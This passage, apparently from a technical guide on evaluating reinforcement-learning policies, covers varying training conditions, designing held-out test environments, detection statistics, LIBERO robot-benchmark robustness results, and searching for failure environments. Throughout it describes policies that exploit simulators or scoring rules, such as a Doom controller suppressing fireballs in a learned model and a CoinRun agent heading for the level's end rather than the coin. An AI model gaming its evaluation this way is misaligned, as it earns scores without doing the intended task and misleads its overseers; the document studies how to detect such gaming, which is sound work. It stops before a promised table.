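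They compared three schedules, in which evolution used the same random set of conditions throughout, a new set every generation, or a new set every 100 generations. They ran 30 replications of each experiment and scored the evolved controllers again in 1,000 random conditions. The table gives each schedule's best average from a further search over settings, with 10 replications per setting. The scores appear to be time steps out of 1,000.

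| Conditions change | Best number of episodes per controller | Average score in 1,000 random conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 200 | 659 |
| Every generation | 25 | 710 |
| Every 100 generations | 25 | 760 |

Controllers scored in a single, unchanging episode reached at most 95 points. Using 200 fixed conditions instead of one added more than 560 points, and changing the conditions every 100 generations added about 100 more. Most of the gain from adding fixed conditions came with the first 50, which gave 646 points; 100 gave 658, almost the same as 200. With 300, the best average fell to 626, because under a fixed budget longer tests leave fewer generations. Picking the best results from a grid of settings introduces selection bias, but the order was the same in the main comparison, where the differences were statistically significant.

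Changing the conditions every 10, 25, 50, 100 or 200 generations gave results that didn't differ significantly. All of these schedules did better than changing the conditions every generation or less often than every 200.

Less overfitting is probably only part of the explanation. Milano and colleagues compared the best controllers with their ancestors from 100 generations earlier and found that behaviour changed fastest under the 100-generation schedule. Faster change was associated with better final scores. They conclude that a new set of conditions helps evolution explore if it lasts long enough for useful changes to spread. They also checked whether particular sets of conditions had happened to help evolution, and found no sign of this.

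Pagliuca and Nolfi repeated the comparison on a harder version of the task with five evolutionary algorithms. A score of 1 means balancing the poles for the full length of every episode, which is probably impossible from some starting states. Each figure is an average over 40 replications, measured on 500 episodes in conditions that evolution had not used for scoring.

| Algorithm | Conditions never change | Change every 25 generations | Change every generation |
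|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | 0.043 | 0.332 | 0.151 |
| CMA-ES | 0.364 | 0.571 | 0.455 |
| xNES | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.567 |
| sNES | 0.325 | 0.384 | 0.483 |
| NEAT | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.166 |

Changing the conditions helped every algorithm except NEAT, but the best schedule depended on the algorithm. SSS, which keeps its best individual controllers, needed the conditions to stay the same for a while between changes, as in the earlier study. For xNES and sNES, which adjust a probability distribution from which they draw new controllers, changing the conditions every generation worked at least as well as any slower schedule.

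Performance was again near its best over a wide range of episode counts. With new conditions every generation, xNES scored 0.087 with one episode per controller, 0.508 with 10, 0.605 with 50, 0.607 with 100 and 0.517 with 1,000. Pagliuca and Nolfi conclude that about 50 episodes were enough for any of the five algorithms, although the best number could change with the budget.

### Retesting the finalists

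Luck can still affect the final choice of controller even when conditions vary during training. Pagliuca and Nolfi warn that the controller with the highest score in a run was usually tested in easy conditions, or ones that happened to suit it, and may do much worse in others. They therefore retest the best controller from each generation in a separate set of random conditions and choose the one with the highest new score.

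In a noticeable share of runs, the best controller appeared in the middle of the run or even near the start, so a team that retested only the last generation to save computation would have missed it.

The second round also has selection bias, because the team again keeps the highest of many scores. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.2, picking the best of 100 equally good finalists after 500 episodes each would still inflate the winner's score by about 0.02. This inflation matters little for the choice, but the winner still needs an audit in held-out environments.

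### Noise as a form of variation

Adding random noise is an easy way to vary episodes without building new environments. Researchers in the 1990s added it to simulated sensors and motors so that controllers couldn't depend on details that a real robot wouldn't reproduce. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (Sofge, Potter and colleagues, 2007) describes an early study by John Grefenstette and colleagues, who found that too much noise in the sensor models was better than too little because it encouraged more general solutions.

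However, Nick Jakobi and colleagues later found that too much noise can also do harm, because evolution may produce controllers that rely on it. For example, a simulated robot might escape from corners only because random jitter in its motors eventually shakes it loose. A real robot with steadier motors would stay stuck. If the noise level is the same in every training episode, a policy can exploit the noise like any other feature the episodes share.

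Sofge and colleagues describe Jakobi's remedy, in which the designer separates the features of the world that matter for the task from those that don't and adjusts the noise accordingly. The resulting controllers ignore the irrelevant features and tolerate variation in the relevant ones. This works well for details that the designer knows are unreliable, but the designer can't deliberately randomize quirks they haven't noticed.

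Candidates can also be scored on varied hardware. Adrian Thompson evolved circuits directly on a reconfigurable chip, and an early one depended on the particular chip and its temperature. In later work with Paul Layzell, he scored each candidate on several chips kept at different temperatures, so circuits that relied on one chip's peculiarities scored badly on the others. Milano and colleagues cite this work as a success for scoring over varied conditions. However, chips in the same laboratory share their surroundings, so the evolved "oscillator" that picked up radio signals from nearby computers might have done equally well on all of them.

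### Randomness in a learned simulator

The clearest measurements of noise hindering an exploit come from the video game Doom. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a scenario where monsters throw fireballs at the player. They trained a neural network on the recordings to predict what happens next, then evolved a small controller entirely inside this learned version of the game. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

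Early controllers found the exploit described in the previous section and kept the monsters from firing. Ha and Schmidhuber made this easier by giving the controller the network's internal state as an input, which they compare to letting it read the game engine's memory. To make the exploit harder, they had the network predict a range of possible next moments and draw one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is.

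They evolved controllers at five temperatures and ran them for 100 episodes in the real game. The figures after each ± are standard deviations.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller got a nearly perfect score in the learned game but did no better in the real game than random play, which scored 210. A team that relied on scores from the learned game would have picked the worst of the five controllers. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored higher in the real game than in the learned one, because the extra randomness made the learned game harder than the real one.

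Part of the improvement came from fixing a flaw in the simulator. At the lowest temperature, the learned monsters never fired, whatever the player did, because the network always produced the same kind of prediction, one without fireballs. The controller therefore couldn't learn to avoid them. Raising the temperature added randomness, which restored the fireballs and also made it harder to control the monsters through precise movements.

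Raising the temperature above 1.15 lowered the real score from 1,092 to 753, though it also made the results more consistent. The simulated scores don't identify 1.15 as the best setting. Ha and Schmidhuber treat the temperature as a parameter to tune, but they could find the best value only by testing in the real game. The standard deviations measure variation between episodes, so they don't show how much retraining the controllers would change the results.

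### Choosing what to randomize

Domain randomization raises the same problem for physical parameters. A range that is too narrow may exclude the real system, and one that is too wide may make the task needlessly hard. Designers usually set the range by hand. In *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that such fixed ranges are often enough to get a policy working on a real robot, but the training does not then optimize the policy's performance on that robot.

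Their method, BayRn, searches for a good range for each simulator parameter, such as the length of a string or the mass of a ball. It chooses an average and a spread for each parameter, trains a policy in simulators drawn from that distribution, and runs the policy a few times on the real robot. It then uses a statistical model of the results to predict which distribution to try next, and stops when the real score passes a target or the budget runs out. They tested it on a swinging pendulum and on a robot arm that catches a ball in a cup, using 700 real episodes across all the methods they compared. BayRn produced policies that worked on both machines while requiring much less prior knowledge about the parameters.

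However, feedback from the real robot doesn't correct a flawed scoring rule. If the robot's own sensors can register a success that didn't happen, the search will favour distributions that produce policies that trigger these false successes. The real episodes also become part of training, so an audit needs new episodes.

A team that adds variation during training should expect a lower score in the original environment. Triebold and Yaman (2023), in *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations*, evolved controllers for four simulated tasks, including two-legged and four-legged walking, while changing the dimensions of the body between generations. These controllers did better on average across many bodies, including ones that evolution hadn't used, than controllers evolved for a single body. However, each single-body controller still did better on the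 body it had evolved for.

### Thousands of levels

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured how many environments a policy needs. They introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a program can generate any number of levels, then trained policies on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Policies trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and some gap remained even at 16,000. The same group later found similar results with Procgen, a set of 16 generated games. In some of these games, the gap closed only after about 10,000 training levels.

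These counts are much higher than the 25 to 200 conditions that worked best for pole balancing. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but one likely reason is that a large network that sees the whole screen can memorize many levels, while a small controller with a handful of sensors has little information for telling conditions apart. Enough environments for one kind of policy may be far too few for another.

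A policy can also close the gap between its scores on training levels and new levels without learning the intended goal. The policy that learned to head for the end of the level instead of the coin was trained on CoinRun. In the original game, the coin is always at the end, so both behaviors earn the same score, however many levels the program generates. Moving the coin to a random place shows which behavior the policy has learned.

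Most of the experiments on evolved controllers are limited because they vary the conditions but not the physics. Milano and colleagues' 1,000 new conditions used the same equations of motion and scoring rule as the old ones. Pagliuca and Nolfi evolved drivers for a simulated racing car and started each episode at a random point on the track. Their best driver scored 5,078, against 4,659 for the best program written by a person, but every episode used the same track, car and physics engine. The result shows that the driver copes with different starting points. If the engine had let cars corner faster than real tyres allow, the driver could have exploited that from every starting point and kept its score in every retest.

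## Building a held-out test: which environments and how many

To audit a finished policy in held-out environments, the tester has to decide what to vary, how many environments to draw and how to summarize the scores. These decisions largely determine which exploits the audit can catch.

### Drawing environments from a distribution

In the basic design, which Whiteson and colleagues proposed in 2011, the evaluator tests on new draws from a stated distribution. They call this distribution a generalized environment, G. To write G down, the designers have to say which conditions they care about and how much each one counts.

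They call the problem they want to prevent environment overfitting. Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, allows an extreme case. The best policy is well known, so a designer could submit an "algorithm" that follows it from the start, which would beat every rival that has to learn.

Designers know G in the open method, while a trusted third party hides it from them in the secret method. Both methods prevent tailoring to a single environment, but only the secret method also guards against tailoring to G.

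A third method, which Whiteson and colleagues call meta-generalized, gives the same protection without secrecy by using a distribution over many versions of G. For a helicopter controller, one version might contain coastal winds and another mountain winds. Each round of testing draws one version and then several environments from it. Designers can know all this without knowing which winds their controller will face. Whiteson and colleagues think the number of episodes required could often be prohibitive.

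Their paper is about learning algorithms that people tune and that keep learning during the test. In their demonstration, they used 25 environments to choose among 3,024 configurations of each algorithm, then ran the chosen configurations in 100 new environments. Each algorithm had 70,000 time steps to learn each new environment. A finished policy usually has no such learning period, so a low score may only mean that the environment contained something unfamiliar.

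The separation between tuning and test environments also applies when a training algorithm takes the designer's place, and it may matter even more. Whiteson and colleagues accept that results from a single environment can mean something if designers try in good faith not to exploit what they know about it, but a training algorithm keeps whatever scores well, including behavior that exploits the environment.

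### What to vary, and how far

The tester should first list the ways the policy might be earning its score, then vary the features of the environment that each one depends on. The settings that are easy to change in a simulator may not include these features.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between nuisance and counterfactual changes to an environment. A nuisance change, such as a new tablecloth or a reworded instruction, doesn't alter the correct action, while a counterfactual change, such as swapping the positions of two objects, requires a different action. A policy that repeats a memorized movement can pass any number of nuisance tests, so a test for memorization needs counterfactual changes too.

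The range of each change also has to be specified. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, published exact ranges for 22 changes to LIBERO, the robot-arm benchmark described earlier. Each change has three strengths. These are some of them:

| Change | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction and mass, multiplied by | 0.8 to 1.25 | 0.67 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Delay before commands take effect | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
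| Share of the camera image hidden | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Largest camera rotation | 5° | 10° | 15° |
| Irrelevant objects added | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The strength of a perturbation can determine whether a policy passes the test. The policy OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5 percent of its normal success rate under mild motion blur, 28.6 percent under medium blur, and 2.2 percent under strong blur. When the instruction contained distracting clauses, it dropped to 0.5 percent even at the mildest setting.

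The range of test environments should cover the conditions expected in deployment, with some margin. A much wider range may include environments where the task is impossible, and failure in those isn't evidence about the policy. One way to check that the tasks are possible is to write a simple program that has information the policy lacks. Chen, Hou and colleagues gave such a program the exact positions of all objects, and it completed 90 of 100 episodes in a set of modified tasks. A learned policy had succeeded in only 11 percent of episodes on those tasks, so most of its failures can't have been due to impossible tasks.

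### Random or evenly spread environments

Drawing test environments at random from the distribution is the simplest choice, and it lets the tester estimate how common failures are. Spacing them evenly can work better when an exploit fails within one continuous range of a single parameter.

Suppose a gait works at every level of friction except in a band that covers 5 percent of the range. Forty random draws will all miss the band 13 percent of the time. If the tester instead divides the range into forty equal slices and draws one value from each, at least one draw will always land in the band. The band is twice as wide as a slice, so it always contains at least one whole slice.

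A full grid over several parameters soon becomes too large. With four values per parameter, five parameters make 1,024 environments and ten make more than a million. Latin hypercube sampling needs far fewer. It divides each parameter's range into slices, uses each slice once and combines the slices at random. Forty environments can cover each parameter as evenly as the grid would, but they may still miss an exploit that fails only under a particular combination, such as low friction with a heavy load.

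In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA-OFT under pairs of changes and found that it did worse than it would have if the changes had independent effects. LIBERO-MOR applies only one change at a time, which makes the cause of a failure easier to identify but can't reveal such interactions. A tester with enough time can test changes both singly and in combination. Deliberately searching for environments where the policy fails, the subject of the next section, finds failures faster but doesn't show how common they are.

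### The same environments for every policy

As in training, using the same environments and starting states for every policy prevents one from winning because it drew easier conditions. It also lets the tester compare two policies environment by environment, though environments where both succeed or both fail don't help to separate them. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares a new method with a baseline on 1,506 shared tasks, with one episode per task. Among tasks with a changed camera, one version of the new method succeeded on 71 where its baseline failed, and failed on 9 where the baseline succeeded. For a version built on a different underlying model, the counts were 31 and 28, a difference that chance could easily produce.

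### Keeping the test environments from the training team

When a program can generate environments freely, the open method requires little secrecy. The training team hands over the finished policy, and someone else then draws the random numbers that determine the test environments. If the ranges for those numbers are only a guess about deployment, hiding the ranges too gives more protection. In either case, the person in charge of the test should not benefit if the policy passes.

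A public benchmark offers less protection, because teams can train on the changes it tests. Fei and colleagues used their own generator to produce more than 20,000 successful training episodes and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its success rate under changed camera positions rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent, and its overall rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9 to 79.5 percent. This is an improvement for anyone whose cameras will move in those ways, but the camera score no longer shows how the policy copes with a kind of change it hasn't trained on.

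Laboratories can also share the evaluation. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes RoboArena, which tests policies on one type of real robot at seven institutions, so no single laboratory controls all the conditions.

### How many environments

Suppose an exploit stops working in a fraction q of the environment distribution. One random draw misses those environments with probability 1 − q, so n independent draws all miss them with probability

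(1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 0.05, 20 draws have a 36 percent chance of missing them all. Reducing that chance to below 5 percent takes 59 draws.

| Exploit fails in | Chance that 20 draws all miss | Draws needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of environments | 0.0001% | 5 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

The more reliable an exploit is, the larger the test has to be.

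These figures assume that the tester notices whenever the exploit fails. But the policy may get a good score by luck, or a drop in its score may look like an ordinary bad episode. If the tester notices only a fraction d of these failures, q × d replaces q in the formula. With q = 0.05 and d = 0.5, a 95 percent chance of detection requires 119 draws instead of 59.

The same formula gives a limit on the failure rate when a policy passes every test. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives the 95 percent upper bound:

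q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The upper bound on the failure rate is 14 percent after 20 environments without a failure, 3 percent after 100, and 0.3 percent after 1,000. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a test with no failures would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The bound applies only to the distribution the test environments came from, and only to failures the test can detect. A policy whose exploit always works will get the same bound as a policy that does the intended task.

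### Why more episodes are not more environments

A tester who runs 200 episodes in each of five environments can report 1,000 episodes but has sampled only five environments. If an exploit fails in 5 percent of environments, there is a 77 percent chance that the five include none of those, however many episodes the tester runs in each. Even if every episode succeeds, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the share of environments where the policy fails is 45 percent.

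The average score has the same problem. Let m be the number of environments and k the number of episodes in each. If the policy's true average varies between environments with standard deviation a, and its score varies between episodes in the same environment with standard deviation b, the variance of the overall average is

a²/m + b²/(m × k)

Extra episodes in the same environment reduce only the second term. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, the standard error is 0.09 for five environments with 200 episodes each, and 0.014 for a thousand environments with one episode each. If new environments take no extra effort to create, the best way to estimate the average from a fixed number of episodes is to run one in each environment. Repeated episodes help later, when the tester wants to check whether a low score in a particular environment was due to chance.

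A test with many episodes per task can look similar in a report to a test with many variants. *RoboSeed* (2026) gives one policy's success rate as 96.75 percent over 2,000 LIBERO episodes, 50 for each of 40 tasks. On LIBERO-Plus, with one episode for each of 10,030 variants, the same policy scored 80.03 percent. The second test covers much more variety, but its variants aren't 10,030 independent environments, because they come from the original LIBERO tasks and use the same simulator. An exploit tied to one task could affect hundreds of variants.

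### How reuse wears out a test set

A test with 59 environments lets through about 5 percent of policies whose exploit fails in one environment in twenty. If a team tests 20 such policies, and their exploits fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one passes is 63 percent. With 117 environments, the chance that any of the 20 passes is at most 5 percent.

This calculation assumes that the team finished all 20 policies before anyone drew the environments. Reuse causes more trouble when the team makes repairs between tests, especially if the tester reveals which environments a policy failed in. After enough rounds, the policy may pass in all 59 environments and still fail as often as before in others.

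When environments are too expensive to replace for every audit, the tester can limit the report to whether the policy passed, record how many policies have already been tested on the set, and reserve some environments for the final decision.

### What each summary hides

The invented example now has 100 test environments. The honest policy scores 0.70 everywhere. Each exploiting policy scores 0.95 where its exploit works and 0.30 where it fails.

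| Policy | Mean | Lowest score | Mean of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Exploit fails in 90 of 100 | 0.365 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Exploit fails in 10 | 0.885 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Exploit fails in 5 | 0.918 | 0.30 | 0.625 |
| Exploit fails in 2 | 0.937 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Exploit never fails | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The mean can hide a complete failure under one kind of change, as well as exploits that work in most environments. In LIBERO-MOR, OpenVLA-OFT kept 53 percent of its normal success rate on average over all 22 changes, but only 0.4 percent when the instruction contained distracting clauses. The mean also depends on the mix of tests. Ten of the 22 changes affect the camera image, so they make up almost half of the average. A team whose robots suffer mainly from slow network connections would need different weights.

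Averages can mislead even more when the environments use different scoring scales. Whiteson and colleagues point out that Mountain Car gives −1 for each time step but could just as easily give −1,000, which would let it dominate any average. They suggest counting the environments in which one policy outscores the other, then using a sign test to check whether chance could explain the difference. In a mixed set of three tasks, the algorithm configuration with the best average was significantly worse by this measure than another.

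However, counting wins also has a weakness for detecting exploits, because it ignores the size of each loss. In the invented example, an exploit wins by this count if it works in just over half of the environments, but it must work in about 62 percent of them to win on average.

The lowest score reveals any exploit that fails at least once in the test, but not how often it fails. The score is also sensitive to a single unlucky episode or impossible environment. Because it tends to fall as the test grows, a tester can't fairly compare lowest scores from tests of different sizes.

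The mean of the worst tenth is less sensitive to one bad result than the lowest result is, but it can miss rare failures. In the example, an exploit that fails in fewer than about 4 percent of environments still has a better worst-tenth mean than the honest policy. Both measures also need more than a single pass or fail per environment. If one policy succeeds in 85 of 100 environments and another succeeds in only 20, both policies score 0 on both measures. Averaging the results within each kind of change first avoids this.

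A full table of results by environment shows all of these patterns, but it takes work to read, and some entries will be low by chance. LIBERO-MOR covers seven policies and 66 combinations of change and strength, for a total of 462 success rates. Each comes from 200 episodes, so a rate near 50 percent has a standard error of at least 3.5 percentage points.

### LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus

Robot manipulation provides a recent test of these ideas. Vision-language-action models are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually train them to imitate recorded demonstrations, and many compare them on the LIBERO benchmark, which supplies 50 demonstrations for each task. Several models now succeed in at least 97 percent of LIBERO episodes.

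*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO tests policies on the tasks they trained on, with only slight differences in where objects start. It changes the appearance and positions of objects, the wording of instructions, the tasks themselves and the surroundings. Policies that had scored above 90 percent fell to zero in some of these conditions. In one set of tasks with changed positions, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, and the newer π0.5 succeeded 38 percent of the time.

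They also removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the robot still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, the robot made almost the same movement. Zhou, Xu and colleagues conclude that the high scores largely reflect rote memorization.

LIBERO-Plus changed seven features of the test. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of three of the ten policies that Fei and colleagues tested.

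| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

The fairly small falls in success rate for reworded instructions don't necessarily show that the policies understand language well. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four sets of tasks when Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success rates dropped almost to zero, and policies often carried out the original task.

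### A fault in the test itself

Chen, Hou and colleagues later found a fault in LIBERO-PRO's published code. When testing reworded instructions and changed tasks, the code gave the policy the original instruction but judged success by the new task. They report that the maintainers have acknowledged the problem. A policy could therefore fail a changed task because it followed the instruction it received, or appear robust to rewording when it had not received the reworded instruction.

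They corrected the fault and tested two newer policies with 500 episodes for each change in each of the four sets of tasks. These are the averages over the four sets, in percent:

| Condition | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 96 | 93 |
| Reworded instruction | 96 | 92 |
| Changed object appearance | 87 | 77 |
| Swapped positions | 27 | 1 |
| Changed task | 26 | 20 |

Scores on changed tasks therefore still fall sharply after the correction, but they no longer collapse completely. The fault did not affect the scores for swapped positions, because those tests keep the original instruction.

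### The benchmarks of 2026

Several groups have since built further versions of LIBERO. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduces LIBERO-CF, which gives new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. It also records whether the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, even if the robot fails the task. This helps distinguish a policy that chose the wrong object from one that chose the right one and dropped it. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) varies the robot's hardware set-up.

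In LIBERO-MOR, seven policies that succeeded 79 to 97 percent of the time in the original tests averaged 40 to 63 percent under the changes. The ranking also changed. AVA-VLA scored 95 percent and CogACT 94 percent in the original tests, but under the changes AVA-VLA scored 50 percent and CogACT 58 percent.

In LIBERO-MOR, hiding part of the camera image hurt performance most on average. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), which covers about 196,000 simulated episodes and 200 on a real robot, reports that models often succeed even when something hides most of an object. The two results don't necessarily conflict. LIBERO-MOR places its mask at random, so it can cover the gripper or the target location, and LIBERO-VPro also found that performance fell sharply when the policies couldn't see the details of contact. Benchmarks can use the same name for different tests, so a tester needs to check the exact settings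 before comparing scores.

### Gaming, memorization or fragility?

A fall in the score alone doesn't show what caused it. When blur or a moved camera makes a policy fail at a task whose correct action hasn't changed, the simplest explanation is that the policy is fragile and can't cope with the new images.

The way a policy fails can be evidence of memorization. Chen, Hou and colleagues changed the instruction or the scene for π0.5 and watched 381 of the resulting episodes. In 69 percent of them, the robot carried out the original task, another task from its training or a mixture of the two. In 27 percent it followed the change at least approximately, and in only 4 percent did its behaviour become incoherent. The 69 percent figure rises to 87 percent after excluding two kinds of change for which the familiar behaviour could still be correct.

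In nine episodes, the researchers swapped two objects and then moved the one now in the target's usual place by 10 centimetres. The robot followed that object to its new position every time, although the instruction named the other one. The policies had learned which place to reach for, but they could adjust their aim rather than simply replay fixed movements.

An experiment on a real robot arm supports the view that narrow training data caused the problem. A policy trained on 400 demonstrations in a single layout succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with objects in new positions, while one trained on 400 demonstrations spread over four layouts succeeded in 30.

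How far a policy's success rate falls in varied environments is a poor guide to whether it has memorized its training examples. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, built a controller with no trained policy. It stores about 137,000 moments from the LIBERO demonstrations, finds the 13 most similar to the current situation and blends the movements that followed them. It succeeded in 91.7 percent of LIBERO episodes and 82.4 percent of 420 LIBERO-Plus variants. That was the smallest fall of any policy they tested, and its score on the variants beat seven of nine trained models. A policy can therefore score well on such variants while relying entirely on stored examples, probably because many of the changes leave the recorded movements usable.

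None of this is good evidence of specification gaming. In the original LIBERO tasks, a robot that puts the bowl on the plate has normally done what the designers asked, so its score there is mostly deserved. The drop in score then reflects worse performance in the new conditions rather than the loss of points gained by gaming. Training by imitation also gives a policy no direct reward for exploiting flaws in LIBERO's success checkers, though developers who publish only their best-scoring versions could select for this by accident. The judgement changes if the intended outcome is a general understanding of instructions, because many policies earned their original scores without that ability.

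These benchmarks are also poorly suited to finding gaming. LIBERO-MOR deliberately keeps the original success checkers, and its variants run in the same simulator as LIBERO. A policy that had learned to satisfy a faulty checker could therefore do so under all 22 changes. Detecting it would require a second way of judging the same episodes.

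## Searching for environments where an exploit stops working

If an exploit fails in only one environment in 100,000, testers must draw about 300,000 environments at random to have a 95 percent chance of including one where it fails. Few teams can run that many episodes on every policy. Teams can instead search for these environments, using the results of earlier episodes to choose which to try next.

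### The search loop

A basic search goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of environments at random.
2. Run the policy in each one and measure how badly it does.
3. Make new environments by slightly changing the ones where it did worst, or by combining features of two of them.
4. Run the policy in the new batch, and repeat until the budget runs out.
5. Check whether a competent policy could have succeeded in the worst environments.

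If a walking robot's score drops a little on a damp floor, the search tries wetter floors. This works when the score falls gradually as the environment gets closer to one where the exploit stops working. A pass-or-fail result gives much less guidance, because every environment gives the same result until the first failure. For this reason, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, search for low total scores and record passes and failures separately.

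The last step matters because the surest way to lower a policy's score is to make its task impossible. Designers can sometimes rule this out in advance. In one of Mazouni and colleagues' tests, a two-legged robot crosses ground with pits, steps and stumps spaced far enough apart that an ideal policy could pass them all.

Mazouni and colleagues also describe a method by Eniser and colleagues that tests a policy in an environment and in an easier version of it. A policy that succeeds in the original but fails in the easier version has a fault, since the easier task was clearly possible. This comparison could work well for finding exploits. If a robot reaches its goal by bouncing off a wall, removing the wall makes the task easier for a robot that walks there, but the bounce no longer works.

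### Learning from weaker policies

When a policy almost never fails, there are few failures to guide the search. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) faced this problem with a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing. After nearly 300,000 training episodes, a typical policy fell only once in 110,000 episodes. Collecting enough falls to learn what causes them would have taken far longer than the training.

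Earlier versions of the policy fell much more often, and the training records included their falls. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To test the final policy, they drew many starting conditions, ran the policy only in the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this with new draws until it failed.

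They tried this on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car. For the car, the shape of the track varied, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The table gives the expected number of episodes before the first failure. Each figure, including the saving, is a median over five policies, so the saving doesn't exactly match the other two columns.

| Task | Random testing | Learned predictor | Saving |
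|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

Random testing would have taken about 77 hours to find a fall by the humanoid. Training the predictor took 70 minutes, and using it to find a fall took another 6 minutes.

A simpler method is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures during training. On the humanoid, this took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, but it found none for one policy that could still fall. Training can teach a policy to handle the particular cases it encountered without removing the underlying weakness.

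The predictor works only if the final policy fails in ways related to the failures of its weaker versions. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) offers some support for this. In its experiments, failures clustered in similar environments, and these clusters appeared across policies trained for the same task by different algorithms. Other failures were scattered outside the clusters.

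The assumption may hold less well for exploits than for ordinary weaknesses. In the hide-and-seek experiment, for example, box surfing appeared only after hundreds of millions of episodes. Earlier records would show where seekers failed to find hiders, but not where surfing fails.

Training records can also be out of date. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran 4,547 recorded environments from a simulated parking task with the final policy. The policy succeeded in 71 environments recorded as failures, more than half of all the recorded failures, and failed in 20 recorded as successes. A team that relied on the records would have credited its search with finding faults that training had already fixed.

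### Estimating how often the policy fails

Testers can use a search to estimate how common failures are only if they apply importance weighting. To do that, they have to know how much more often the search draws each environment than ordinary sampling would.

Suppose that 1 percent of floors are slippery, and that a policy falls on a fifth of those and never on other floors. Its true failure rate is 0.2 percent. If a search picks slippery floors half the time, the policy will fall in 10 percent of episodes. Slippery floors are fifty times too common in the search, so counting each fall as one fiftieth of a fall brings the estimate back to 0.2 percent.

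In general, let p(x) be the probability of environment x in the original distribution and q(x) its probability in the search. Let c be 1 if the policy fails and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated failure rate over n episodes is

[c₁ p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + cₙ p(xₙ)/q(xₙ)] / n

The estimate is right on average as long as the search has some chance of drawing every environment where the policy can fail. It varies least when q(x) is proportional to p(x) multiplied by the square root of the probability of failure in x. Uesato and colleagues used their predictor to approximate this distribution. For a 95 percent chance of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, they needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 on the driving task, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 on the humanoid. These reductions, of 14 and 34 times, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because a good estimate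 has to cover every kind of failure.

If the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous environment as safe, the search will rarely draw it. Most tests will then miss that environment and underestimate the failure rate. The occasional test that draws it will overestimate the rate, because the environment gets a very large weight. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running ordinary random tests, and using the estimate from those if they find several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes.

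Better estimates also help a team choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different stages of training. Under random testing, 36 of them never fell, so the results gave no reason to prefer one of these over another. The researchers used the predictor to select a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

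### Looking for many different failures

A search for the lowest score can return hundreds of versions of the same failure. A team looking for exploits would usually find one example each of ten different failures more useful.

Mazouni and colleagues adapted a technique called quality diversity, which keeps the best result for each of many kinds of behaviour. In a simulated moon landing, for example, they sorted episodes into a 50-by-50 grid by where the spacecraft first touched the ground and how fast it was descending. One algorithm, MAP-Elites, kept the environment with the lowest score in each cell and changed these environments slightly to produce new candidates. Another, Novelty Search, searched only for behaviour unlike any it had already found, regardless of score.

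They gave each method 5,000 tests per task and repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows how many more failures each method found than random testing did.

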